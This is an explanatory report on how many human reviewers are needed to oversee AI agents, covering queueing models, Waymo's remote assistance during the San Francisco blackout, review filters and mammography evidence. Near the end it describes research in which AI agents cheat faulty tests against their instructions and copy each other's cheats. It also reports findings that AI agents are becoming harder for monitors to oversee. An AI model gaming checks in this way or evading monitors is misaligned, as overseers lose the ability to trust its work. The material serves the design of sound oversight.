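On busy days, reviewers save about 1.5 minutes per change by leaving out steps, which is how they get through all 80. Most of the saving comes from skipping the separate test, which they run on 90% of changes when they have time and on 38% when they don't. If some errors show up only in that test, reviewers can catch at most 38% of them on busy days, down from 90%. More reviewers or fewer changes would probably help.

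Extra staff would do little to get the agents' logs read, because reviewers ignore them almost as often on quiet days. Perhaps the logs are hard to read, or nobody has explained why they matter. The company should ask its reviewers why they skip the logs before it hires anyone. If it looked only at what reviewers omit on busy days, it would see two neglected checks and might wrongly blame both on load. If it tracked only whether someone had read each change, it would report 98% coverage on its busiest days and see no problem.

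Busy days may differ from quiet ones in more than workload. If agents make hundreds of trivial edits just before a product launch, reviewers may reasonably skip the separate test, so the company should compare changes of similar size and risk. It also needs more than a few busy days and a few quiet ones. Ten busy days would provide 8,000 changes, but one absent colleague or broken testing tool can affect every review that day, so the evidence is closer to ten observations than to 8,000. Varying the workload at random, as in a test of two oversight ratios, would give a more reliable answer.

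A time stamp shows only that somebody opened a log, and they may not have read it. Once reviewers know the company counts time stamps, some will click through logs to keep their numbers up. Reid and colleagues suggest picking completed pieces of work and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in. A reviewer who opened the log but can't describe what the agent did probably didn't read it.

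Some required checks may not be worth doing, as the nurses who let patients sleep may have judged. To help find out, the company can plant errors that the agent's log would reveal and compare how many its reviewers catch with and without reading the log. If another check catches the same errors, the company can drop the log from the list and save a minute per change. If reviewers miss the errors whenever they skip the log, the company has to make time for them to read it.

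## Calculating how many reviewers are needed

A company that knows how long a careful check takes can calculate how many reviewers it needs. For finished work that can wait, it divides the total hours of checking by the hours each reviewer has available. If agents stop and wait for answers, this division will give too low a number, because several agents may need answers at once.

### Reviewing all the finished work

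At the invented company, agents make 4,000 changes a day and each reviewer can do 60 careful reviews, so

reviewers needed = 4,000 / 60 = 66.7.

The company needs 67 reviewers at work every day, or one for every three agents. If holidays, illness and training keep people away one working day in eight, it has to employ 77.

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on how long each review takes. If each takes half an hour, as a 100-line change would, the company needs 334 reviewers, more than it has agents. The calculation should use the mean review time rather than the median, because a few very long reviews can take up much of the day.

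Suppose the 67 reviewers catch 80% of the day's 40 serious errors. They spend 400 hours finding 32 errors, or 12.5 hours per error. Many errors would take less time than that to fix, so most companies will have to sample or filter the changes before review.

If ten reviewers checked every change, they would have 54 seconds for each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewing everything with a fixed staff keeps up "the appearance of equal scrutiny" while each case gets less scrutiny. The author hasn't measured how many more errors get through.

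Reviewers may also have to correct the errors they miss and handle the resulting complaints. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this rework in its model of people who check AI drafts. Suppose that at 54 seconds per change, the ten reviewers catch 20% of errors and miss the remaining 32, each of which later takes them an hour to fix. The repairs use 32 of their 60 hours and leave only 25 seconds for each new change, so they will probably miss even more errors.

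### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have long studied how many robots one person can operate, a number they call fan-out. Their method also works for agents that stop to ask for help. Suppose an agent works alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of a person's attention. It takes up a tenth of that person's time, so one person can serve ten such agents. In general,

fan-out = (time alone + interaction time) / interaction time.

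The idea comes from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) describes experiments in which people used simulated robots to search mazes for targets. Each person had 18 robots. Participants raced in groups of eight for cash prizes, because some earlier participants had barely tried. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at any moment.

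| Type of robot | Fan-out with many obstacles | Fan-out with fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off it | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way round it | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Olsen and Wood couldn't time the interactions directly, because most of the work happens in a person's head, so they divided the average time a robot kept moving by the fan-out. In the mazes with many obstacles, the result was close to 3 for every type of robot, which fits the formula because the controls were identical. A smaller display, which made people scroll around the maze, raised the result by 25% to 46%. Similar people could therefore keep between one and nine robots busy, depending on the robot, the maze and the screen.

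The researchers first measured how long a robot could run before it got stuck. This overestimated how long people would leave it alone, because people often stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming, and gave short instructions to robots they didn't trust. A company should therefore time how long its reviewers leave an agent alone, even if the agent could run for longer.

Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, report that Olsen and Wood found a plateau at about eight robots, after which adding more brought diminishing returns. Eight is a poor basis for a staffing limit. In their 2004 paper, Olsen and Wood only sketch the plateau, suggest that it might lie between 4 and 12 robots, and explain that measuring it would take too many trials. Becker, Ertel and McLurkin also stress that the plateau depends on the task. In their online game, where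 a single command moved every robot, players pushed an object through a maze fastest with about 130 robots.

### Waiting and regaining context

A person can serve ten agents at full speed only if the agents take turns. If they ask at random times, some will ask while the person is busy. In a standard queueing model where answers also vary in length and average 3 minutes, each of the ten agents waits about 6 minutes, on average, before the person starts answering it. With seven agents, the wait is about 3 minutes.

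Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured this kind of delay. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones. When a drone had to wait because the operator was busy with another one, the delay averaged 35 seconds. When it waited because the operator hadn't noticed that it needed anything, the delay averaged 264 seconds. The researchers added both to the formula:

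fan-out = time alone / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

This lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator. Capacity fell by 36% even when the software armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators whose software suggested improvements to the schedule became so absorbed in perfecting it that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

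In the example, 3 minutes of waiting would reduce the fan-out from 10 to 5.5. That reduction is too large for an agent that stops safely, because its waiting doesn't take any of the reviewer's time. It makes more sense for a drone heading into danger, or for an agent that is making a mistake and hasn't asked for help. Agents often fail to flag their own problems, so a staffing calculation based only on their requests leaves out the time needed to find the ones in trouble.

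Reviewers also need time to remember what an agent was doing. Olsen and Wood counted this time as part of the interaction and expected it to increase as a person took on more robots. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure it, because they could tell from mouse movements when someone turned to a drone but not when that person understood its situation. If a reviewer needs 2 minutes to catch up before giving a 3-minute answer, the fan-out falls from 10 to 6.4.

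*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people spent 23.9 and 13.8 seconds intervening when they worked with web agents in two different settings. If an agent works alone for 27 minutes and then needs 24 seconds of interaction, the formula gives a fan-out of 68. But someone working alongside one agent already knows what it is doing. Someone overseeing 68 would have to find out before answering, so a company that times only the answers will overestimate how many agents each person can oversee.

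Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Limiting this share, called utilisation, to 70% would allow each reviewer seven agents instead of ten. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo likewise suggest that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

### Why staffing to the average fails

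Suppose the company's 200 agents each ask for help twice an hour, and each answer takes 3 minutes. Answering these 400 requests takes 20 hours of work every hour, which keeps 20 people busy on average. Dividing the 200 agents by a fan-out of ten also gives 20 people.

Twenty people aren't enough, however, because requests arrive unevenly. Reviewers who are idle when few requests arrive can't save that time for later, so when many arrive, a queue forms that nobody has spare time to clear. Over a long day the queue tends to keep growing.

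The Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer Agner Erlang developed for telephone exchanges, shows how much spare capacity helps. Let a be the number of people busy on average, c the number of reviewers and s the average time an answer takes. With

B = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a),

the chance that a request has to wait is

P = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B),

and the average wait, counting requests that don't wait at all, is P × s / (c − a). Here a is 20 and s is 180 seconds.

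| Reviewers | Agents per reviewer | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9.5 | 95% | 76% | 137 seconds |
| 22 | 9.1 | 91% | 57% | 51 seconds |
| 25 | 8.0 | 80% | 21% | 7.5 seconds |
| 29 | 6.9 | 69% | 4% | 0.8 seconds |

Adding a 22nd reviewer cuts the average wait by more than half. With 25 reviewers there is almost no queue, and the main reason to hire more is to keep each reviewer busy less than 70% of the time.

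*SARC* (2026) applies the same formula to agents' requests and argues that having a human in the loop is "a measurable property of the queueing system". It also points out that a company must consider how many people will answer when it decides when agents must ask. If a stricter rule made each agent ask 2.2 times an hour instead of twice, the requests would keep 22 people busy on average, so a team of 22 could no longer keep up.

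Unnecessary questions delay important ones. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of two coding agents that need the same person at the same moment. One asks which time zone to use in a sales report. If it could have found the answer itself, its question needlessly delayed the other agent.

The size of the team matters as well as the ratio. In the same kind of model, when one reviewer works alone with nine agents, each agent waits almost 5 minutes per request. When 22 reviewers share 200 agents, there are also about nine agents per reviewer, but the average wait is 51 seconds because somebody is usually free. But reviewers who share agents often have to help one they haven't seen before. If that adds 18 seconds to each answer, 22 reviewers will again fall behind.

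Erlang C also assumes that agents keep sending requests at the same rate while they wait. Agents that stop while waiting will send fewer requests, so their actual waits will be somewhat shorter. A more serious problem is that queueing models usually assume people work at the same speed and accuracy however long the queue gets. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own model. Reviewers may hurry when requests pile up, so the catch rate could fall even if waits stay close to the forecast.

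### When requests double

Suppose a tool that all the agents use breaks, and requests double to 800 an hour. Each reviewer can answer 20 an hour, so 22 reviewers answer 440. The backlog follows a simple rule, which *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses in its simulation of teams of people and agents:

new backlog = old backlog + requests − answers.

The backlog grows by 360 requests an hour. After an hour, a new request has to wait 49 minutes. If the tool is then repaired and requests return to normal, the reviewers can answer only 40 more an hour than arrive, so they need nine hours to catch up. With three more reviewers, 25 in total, the backlog would still reach 300 after an hour, but they would clear it in three hours instead of nine.

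This assumes that agents do other work while they wait, and so keep raising new requests. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, the queue levels off with about 90 agents waiting and 22 being helped, which leaves only 88 of the 200 working.

### Waymo's 70 assistants

Robotaxi companies also face this problem. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant.

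The assistants answer questions from those vehicles rather than watching them. When a vehicle encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a shared pool, and an assistant suggests an answer, which the vehicle can reject. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo says that this exchange usually takes seconds and that vehicles resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone replies. It forecasts how many assistants it needs by city and time of day. Each assistant can answer only the types of question they are certified for, so far fewer than 70 may be available for any one question.

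The ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant doesn't show whether 70 assistants are enough, because it doesn't account for how often vehicles need help. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. Suppose each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds, which is an invented figure. The 70 assistants would be busy 3% of the time if vehicles needed an answer once every ten rides, but 85% of the time, well above the 70% limit, if they needed three answers per ride.

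Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, how often their vehicles need help. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo argued in its letter that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its vehicles drive, because the vehicles resolve most requests alone, and that publishing the number would help competitors. The first argument may be right about driving, but it doesn't apply to staffing, because Waymo could report only the requests that a person answers and how long each one takes.

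Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate the autonomous vehicle industry's use of remote assistants. He also plans legislation that would include reporting requirements. China already sets a ratio of remote assistants to robotaxis, but it is hard to tell whether any ratio is adequate without knowing how often the vehicles request help.

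Fast answers can also be wrong. A federal investigation cited in Markey's report found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

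Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the vehicles coped well for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the vehicles sent far more requests for confirmation than usual, and answers took longer. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that some vehicles then stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, although some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The vehicle eventually drove on by itself in more than 96% of cases. People had to retrieve vehicles at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

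The surge also overwhelmed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) report that the city's emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire.

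The city received most of its reports about stopped vehicles between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. You would expect some delay from a backlog, which takes time to clear even after new requests fall. But Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received, so outsiders can't calculate how many assistants would have been enough.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation supports this. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. A rule that produces a few requests an hour from a small fleet can produce hundreds from a large one, and a blackout causes many vehicles to send requests at the same time.

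Erlang C assumes that one agent's request doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption fails when software agents share a model, tools and permissions, as they often do, because one fault can then stop hundreds of them within minutes. Past averages are little help in predicting how many requests will arrive at once.

### Preparing for a surge

A company could keep enough reviewers on duty for its worst hour, but most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so vehicles there request fewer confirmations, and it gets an alert when questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. At the invented company, a reviewer who notices that 50 agents are asking about the same broken tool could send them all one answer, though a wrong answer would then affect all 50.

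Another option is to pause some of the agents. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it tracks how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. It can also call in more assistants or transfer work to another centre. If requests at the invented company doubled to 800 an hour, pausing 100 of its 200 agents would bring requests back to 400 an hour.

On-call reviewers help only if there are enough of them. Suppose the company's requests stay at 800 an hour and extra reviewers arrive after half an hour, when 180 requests are waiting. With 20 extra people, the team of 42 can answer 840 requests an hour and clears the backlog in four and a half hours. With 30 extra, the team of 52 can answer 1,040 an hour and clears it in 45 minutes.

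During the surge, the order of the queue matters too. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared rules for deciding which of 100 simulated robots should get help first. The best rule achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the alternatives. Part of that gain came from what the robots learned from the help, so a company whose agents don't learn this way should expect a smaller gain. Since the blackout, Waymo has also begun to sort urgent problems from the rest, according to SFCTA.

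The company also has to decide what an agent does when nobody answers. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, told Markey that its trucks will pull off the road safely if they need help and get no reply. *SARC* recommends refusing the action by default. That works well when an agent tries to delete a file, but stopping can sometimes do harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records could leave them unusable, much as a robotaxi that stops in a junction blocks traffic.

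Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 drone study, said after the blackout that regulators need to oversee how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). San Francisco wants companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets. Two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author proposed that robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive. The invented company could run a simple version by adding enough harmless test questions to double its agents' requests for an hour, then timing how long its reviewers take to clear the queue. Some of those questions should contain deliberate errors, to show whether the reviewers keep up by reading less carefully.

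## Choosing what people review

The invented company would need 67 reviewers to carefully read all 4,000 changes its agents make each day. If it has only ten, they have 60 hours a day between them, enough to carefully review 600 changes, or 15% of the total. They can skim everything, carefully review 600 changes chosen at random, or let an automated filter choose which changes they read.

### Three ways to use ten reviewers

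A person who skims everything has 54 seconds for each change, enough to read three lines of code at the recommended speed. No published test appears to have measured what people catch when they have that little time to check agents' work. The English mammogram readers found just as many cancers when they spent about that long on each case, but they are specialists looking for one disease in one kind of image.

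A random sample of 600 changes contains, on average, six of the day's 40 serious errors. Careful reviewers with a catch rate of 80% find 4.8 of those six, or 12% of the day's total. Skimming finds more only if skimmers catch more than 12%, which they may well do if many errors are obvious. But skimmers would probably miss the subtle kinds every day, whereas a random sample includes some errors of every common kind. Random sampling also lets the company estimate how many errors its agents make.

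A filter, which can be a set of rules or another AI model, checks every change and flags the suspicious ones for a person to review. Suppose it flags 70% of the changes with serious errors and 14% of the sound ones. Reviewers then receive 28 changes with serious errors and about 554 sound ones, and they have time to read all 582 carefully. They catch 80% of the 28 errors, or 56% of all the serious errors that day.

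| Policy | Changes read | Errors among them | Errors caught (of 40) | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim everything | 4,000 | 40 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Review a random 15% | 600 | 6 | 4.8 | 12% |
| Review what the filter flags | 582 | 28 | 22.4 | 56% |

With the filter, reviewers find a serious error in about one change in 21, compared with one in 100 without it. That may raise their catch rate a little, since people are less likely to flag an error when errors are rare.

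The 56% figure depends on reviewers catching flagged errors at the same rate as other errors. If the filter mostly flags obvious errors, reviewers could catch all 28, or 70% of the total. If it is best at finding errors that people overlook, reviewers may dismiss some of its correct warnings, as mammogram readers did with 13 cancers that an AI system had flagged, and the overall catch rate could be as low as 50%.

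### When the filter misses more

The overall catch rate falls in proportion to the share of errors the filter flags.

| Errors the filter flags | Changes sent to reviewers | Errors caught (of 40) | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 590 | 28.8 | 72% |
| 70% | 582 | 22.4 | 56% |
| 50% | 574 | 16.0 | 40% |
| 30% | 566 | 9.6 | 24% |
| 15% | 560 | 4.8 | 12% |

At 15%, the filter is no more useful than a random sample. The number of changes sent to reviewers stays almost the same, because almost all of those changes are false alarms. A company that watched only the queue wouldn't notice that its filter had become much worse. Reviewers would find fewer errors, which the company could easily mistake for better work by the agents.

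Setting the filter to flag more changes doesn't necessarily help. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for reviewers, this filter would have to flag 37% of sound changes to flag 90% of errors. Reviewers would receive about 1,500 changes and have time for 600. They would catch 11 errors, half as many as before, if they picked those 600 at random, but would do about as well as before if they started with the most suspicious changes.

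Sorting the queue is therefore at least as important as choosing the cut-off. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes such a queue for correcting two collections of English sentences translated into formal logic. An AI judge assessed each translation. People were to start with the cases where it gave no readable verdict, then review those where it was unsure, those it called wrong, and finally those it called right. Accuracy improved fastest early in the queue. The cases without a readable verdict had looked fairly accurate only because the software kept the original translation whenever the judge failed. A company should likewise send a change to a person if its filter crashes or times out.

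### Evidence from breast-cancer screening

Two radiologists read each mammogram in most European screening programmes, so hospitals have a strong reason to find out which mammograms need only one reader. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

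*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44% less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. About 90% of the mammograms had one reader instead of two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. This lowered the average number of readings per mammogram from 2 to 1.1, which accounts for the whole reduction in reading.

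Finding more cancers doesn't show how many the radiologists missed, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

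AusDoc reported in its headline that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but the trial doesn't establish a reduction because the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and they did.

MASAI is good evidence for dropping a second review of low-risk work, but much weaker evidence for dropping the first, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The invented company would leave about 3,400 changes a day unread. The trial also introduced the sorting and the help with detection together, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

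Studies in other countries had similar results. In a Danish programme, reading fell by 33.5% and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000. A British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, found 10.4% more cancers and estimated that its main method could reduce reading by up to 31%. Neither study randomly assigned women as MASAI did. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined 26 studies and found larger and more precise gains in the non-randomised ones, where differences between the groups of women could explain part of the benefit. The researchers support using AI to sort mammograms or as a second reader, but not to replace the radiologist.

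Their review also shows how much filters can vary in quality. It measures this by AUC, which is how often a system gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen cancer than to a randomly chosen healthy case. Guessing gives 50%. The average for AI was 89%, but Ciurescu and colleagues estimate that it could be from 73% to 96% in a new screening programme. The company's hypothetical filter would score about 87%. With the same false alarm rate of 14%, a filter at the bottom of the mammogram range would flag 42% of errors, and one at the top would flag 92%. The company's overall catch rate would then be between 33% and 73%, so it has to test a filter on its own agents' work before relying on it.

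### Agents that report their own confidence

The simplest filter is to ask an agent how sure it is. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level, and any answer with confidence below a cutoff would go to a person. The researchers chose the cutoff using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

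The share of final answers that are right is

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the person gets right. The target was 76%, and the researchers had to be 95% confident that a system would reach it.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. But to meet the target, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted whether it was right. In the half of cases where it was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for GPT-5.4 in its own most confident half.

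No person reviewed any of these answers. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed reviewers would get 90% of cases right, which is optimistic given how people have done when checking agents. Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if reviewers got 68% right, but GPT-5.4 would meet it only if they got at least 81% right.

The ten-point gap is also a noisy measure, because many systems state their confidence in a few round numbers and the cut-off can move only from one to the next. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, but people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's answers and 33.9% of MiniMax's, even though Qwen's confidence was the better guide to which answers were right. Qwen's nearest available cut-off sent far more cases to people than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels and could meet the target only if people reviewed everything. The researchers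 therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets. When they raised the target to 85%, people had to review more than 90% of every system's answers.

An agent's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to calculate how many reviewers it needs. Its stated confidence is also a weak filter. The 16 systems' AUCs ranged from 56% to 71%, well below the invented filter's 87%. At a false alarm rate of 14%, the best system would flag about 38% of errors, and the company's overall catch rate would be 31%.

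An independent checker may do better, because it can look at evidence the agent ignored. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an AI annotator judged that such a checker would have reached the error in 74% of cases, compared with 33% for human review. The annotator worked from records of past runs, and nobody reran the agents with a checker in place.

### Actions that always need a person

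A filter that misses 30% of errors is tolerable for edits that someone can reverse next week, but much less so for payments. A company also cannot count on undoing an agent's mistakes by restoring an earlier saved state. Wang and colleagues point out that this does not reverse what the agent has already done to outside systems. A restored agent may even repeat the action and pay the same bill twice.

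The company can therefore sort changes into tiers by how much damage an error could do.

| Tier | Examples | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible and harmful | Payments, deletions, changes to user accounts | A person approves each one beforehand |
| Flagged by the filter | Unusual or suspicious edits | Reviewers, starting with the most suspicious |
| Everything else | Routine edits | Reviewers check a random sample |

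The company should assign the top tier by what an action does, not by how the agent describes it. A rule covering all changes to user accounts would have stopped the agent that renamed its own account, even though nobody had anticipated that error.

Reviewing everything in the top tier leaves less time for other flagged changes. Suppose 100 of the 4,000 changes are irreversible and one of those contains a serious error. Reviewing all 100 raises the catch rate for such errors from 56% to 80%, so reviewers catch about one more every four working days. But they then have time for only 500 of the other 568 flagged changes. If they choose those at random, they catch 2.6 fewer ordinary errors a day. The rule is worthwhile only if an irreversible error does at least 11 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Deleting a customer database easily meets that threshold, but sending an internal message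 with a wrong date in it doesn't, even though it is also irreversible.

One reason to keep the top tier small is the cost. Another is that a person who has to approve hundreds of harmless actions a day may start approving them by habit. Chatrath and colleagues allow for a separate limit on severe failures, since an overall success rate counts every failure equally. For example, a company could accept a lower overall catch rate as long as the chance of a wrong payment stays below a set level.

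### Checking what the filter leaves out

Reviewers can catch errors the filter misses only if they also look at unflagged work. The company should therefore add a random sample of unflagged changes to the reviewers' queue, without showing which changes were flagged, so that reviewers don't read the unflagged ones less carefully.

The sample has to be fairly large, because errors in unflagged work are rare. At the invented company, the 3,418 unflagged changes contain 12 errors, or about one in 285. After reading everything the filter flags, the ten reviewers have time for 18 more changes a day, or 360 in 20 working days.

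Suppose they find no errors in those 360. By a standard rule of thumb, if n random items contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 360 items, that limit is 0.8%, or up to 28 errors a day, which is as many as the filter flags. So even after a month of clean samples, the filter could be missing half of all errors.

With 100 unflagged changes a day, reviewers would read 2,000 in the same period. If they found six errors, the company could estimate the total in three steps:

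1. At a catch rate of 80%, six errors found means about 7.5 errors in the sample.
2. At that rate, the 3,418 unflagged changes contain about 13 errors a day.
3. The filter flags 28 errors a day, so it catches 28 out of 41, or 68%.

Because six is so few, the plausible range is still about 50% to 86%. Sampling also leaves less time to review flagged changes, which lowers the overall catch rate from 56% to 49%, or about three fewer errors caught a day. A company might reasonably do this for a month after installing a filter and then sample less.

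Seeded errors can test the filter without taking any of the reviewers' time. The company can run hundreds of them through the filter and count how many it flags. The random sample is still necessary for kinds of error that nobody has thought to plant. The company should also record errors that surface later, as MASAI did, and note whether the filter had flagged each one, although this can be slow.

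### Errors that spread between agents

One agent's errors may depend on another's, although the calculations so far treat errors as independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the recent work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

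Catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. In the networks, warnings from honest agents did help, holding cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents tested cheated. These experiments didn't measure how often cheating spreads at real companies, but they are a good reason not to assume errors are scattered evenly.

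Because errors cluster, it matters how a company draws its random sample. Suppose each of its 200 agents makes 20 changes a day, and four agents make all 40 errors. If reviewers read everything from 30 randomly chosen agents, they will miss all four faulty agents on about half of all days. If they read three changes from every agent, which is the same amount of work, they will almost certainly catch at least one error. They can then check the rest of that agent's work, and the work of any agents that could see it. In Vaid's networks, this would have meant checking a group in which nearly half the agents cheated.

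The filter also becomes less predictable. Copies of the same error tend to look alike, so it may flag all of them or none. An average overall catch rate of 56% could mean that reviewers catch 80% of errors on seven days out of ten and nothing on the other three. Because agents readily copy accepted work, letting them build on each other's unreviewed changes is riskier than you would expect from the share of unreviewed work. The company should remove rejected work from any record that other agents can read, because marking it as rejected may not be enough.

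### Filters that get worse

A filter can also get worse without anyone changing it, because the agents it checks change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how well monitors, often other AI models, can detect unwanted behaviour by reading an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

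AISI tested frontier models, and its findings don't show how much worse a given company's filter will become. Ordinary mistakes may stay as easy to detect while unauthorised actions become harder to spot. But a company can't assume that a filter that flagged 70% of errors from last year's agents will flag 70% of errors from this year's. If the share fell to 50%, reviewers would catch six fewer errors a day, and their queue would shrink by only eight changes.

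The company should therefore run its seeded errors through the filter again before it moves its agents to a new model, and review a larger sample of unflagged work for the first few weeks after the move. If the filter does worse, ten reviewers may no longer be enough for 200 agents, even if the new agents make no more errors than the old ones. To get back from 40% to 56% by reviewing random unflagged changes, the company would have to review about 1,370 a day, which would take 23 more reviewers.

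## How cost pressure reduces oversight staff

Hiring 23 more reviewers is expensive, and a company that decides against it may never find out what it lost. Cost pressure can also shrink an existing review team, even if nobody at the company decides to accept more risk.

### What an extra reviewer is worth

Suppose a reviewer at the invented company costs $400 a day and carefully reads 60 randomly chosen changes in that time. If 1% of changes contain a serious error and the reviewer catches 80% of them, that is 0.48 errors caught a day. Employing the reviewer saves money if the average error would do more than $833 of harm (400 / 0.48).

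That calculation counts the harm to everyone. The company itself may bear only part of it, because some of the loss falls on customers and nobody traces some of the errors back to an agent. In general,

break-even harm = daily cost / (errors caught per day × share of harm the employer bears).

If the company bears a quarter of the harm, the break-even point rises to $3,333 per error. If each error does $2,000 of harm, a reviewer who costs $400 a day would prevent $960 of harm a day, but only $240 of that would have fallen on the company. A manager who considers only the company's finances will therefore leave the post empty.

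A good filter makes the next hire look even less worthwhile. Ten reviewers can already read everything the company's filter flags, so an eleventh would read mostly unflagged changes and catch about 0.17 errors a day. To break even on that hire, each error caught would have to prevent about $2,400 of harm if the company bears all the harm, or $9,500 if it bears a quarter.

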